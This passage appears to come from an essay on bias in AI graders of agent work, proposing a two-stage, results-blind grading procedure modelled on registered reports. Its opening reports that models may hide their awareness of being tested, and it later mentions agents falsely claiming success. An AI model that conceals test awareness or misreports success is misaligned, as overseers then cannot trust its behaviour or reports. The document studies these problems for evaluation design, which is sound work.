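For the same reason, it may not be good news when a model says less often that it suspects a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that the model might be less aware of tests or might show its awareness less. OpenAI discusses in the system card for GPT-6 Astra how evaluation awareness limits its tests, and reports that this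 model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures come from tests of how models behave, so they don't show how often a grader suspects that a record is artificial. Measuring that would be harder, because a grader talks about evaluation as part of its job. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that ordinary reasoning about whether an answer is right can look like awareness of a test. Its automated judge labelled 35 reasoning records as showing some awareness and 15 as showing none. A human annotator disagreed with three of the 35 labels and agreed with all 15 of the others.

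The four-version test may give misleading results if the grader suspects it is being tested. If it suspects this in every version, it may check everything more carefully than usual, which could hide its normal bias. If it suspects this only when a record looks odd, it may search the falsified versions harder, which would make its evidence effect larger than in everyday use.

To make the test harder to recognize, the experimenter can mix the test records with ordinary work, use the grader's normal instructions and keep faulty records rare. In a separate set of sessions, the grader could judge the same records and then estimate the chance that each was artificial. If those estimates are higher for falsified records than for sound ones with neutral edits, the faults are making the records look artificial. The experimenter could also tell the grader in a random half of sessions that it is being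 tested. If its verdicts hardly change, suspicion probably has little effect on them, although the grader might suspect a test in the other half too.

### Judging the process before the outcome

If a test finds that a grader favours expected conclusions, one remedy is to have it judge the process before it sees the outcome. Journals have tried this with human reviewers. In 1966, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed that referees judge research only by its procedures. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) traces the idea from his proposal to the modern format, which journals first offered in 2013. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before doing the study. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are. Later, reviewers check only whether the researchers followed the plan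 and drew justified conclusions. More than 300 journals have adopted the format, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

Registered reports contain far fewer positive results than ordinary papers. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found in *An Excess of Positive Results* that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports. A parapsychology journal used a similar format from 1976 to 1992. *Registered reports*, an analysis of its papers, found that 8.4% of the statistical tests in registered reports were significant, compared with 28.4% in the other papers.

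Less bias among reviewers could explain only part of these gaps, because registered reports also remove much of the incentive for authors to hide disappointing results or change their hypotheses after seeing the data. Chambers and Tzavella add that authors might use the format to test riskier ideas, or that more careful authors might choose it.

There is some evidence that registered reports are also of higher quality. Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) reports that 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparable papers, reading the methods before the results. The registered reports had higher average ratings on all 19 criteria, with large differences in rigour and small ones in novelty. But studies weren't randomly assigned to the format. *The Registered Revisions Project* describes randomised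 experiments on a related format, for which the Center is now recruiting journals. Authors also don't always keep to their plans. The Transmitter reports that the lead researcher on a study of brain-recording research concluded that registered reports are "not the panacea we were hoping".

An agent has usually finished its work before a grader sees it, so results-blind review is a closer model. In this process, authors already have their results, but reviewers judge the introduction and methods without seeing them. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* announced a trial of this at the journal *BMC Psychology* and cited an earlier one at a politics journal, where authors and reviewers found the process acceptable, although the numbers were small. Authors can still choose their most flattering analysis before they submit. A grader is better able to detect this, because a complete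 trajectory includes the queries the agent tried and abandoned.

For the shop's agent, the grader would first see the request and the steps, without the result of the last query or the final reply. It would decide whether the agent's method could support either answer, and the software would save that verdict. The grader would then see the rest and judge only whether the reply followed from the result. It could reopen the saved verdict only if the result revealed a fault, such as more purchases than visits. In the first stage, the grader can already see the wrong calendar, but the records that end in 288 and 243 purchases are identical, so the conclusion can't affect the verdict.

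Hiding results from the grader is harder for agents than for papers. An agent often chooses its next step based on what it has just found, so hiding every result would make its choices impossible to judge, but leaving some in may reveal the answer. A grader with tools could also look up the hidden result in the database, so it would need restricted access during the first stage.

No one seems to have published a trial of this procedure with AI graders. The nearest evidence comes from Advani's experiment, where graders became slightly better at detecting false claims of success when they couldn't see the agent's last message. A trial could run the four-version test with ordinary grading and with the two-stage procedure. In the worked example, the procedure should raise the evidence effect for expected conclusions from 12 points towards 35 without making the grader fail more sound records.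 It might instead make the grader too lenient, since Mahoney's reviewers gave the benefit of the doubt to results they had not seen.
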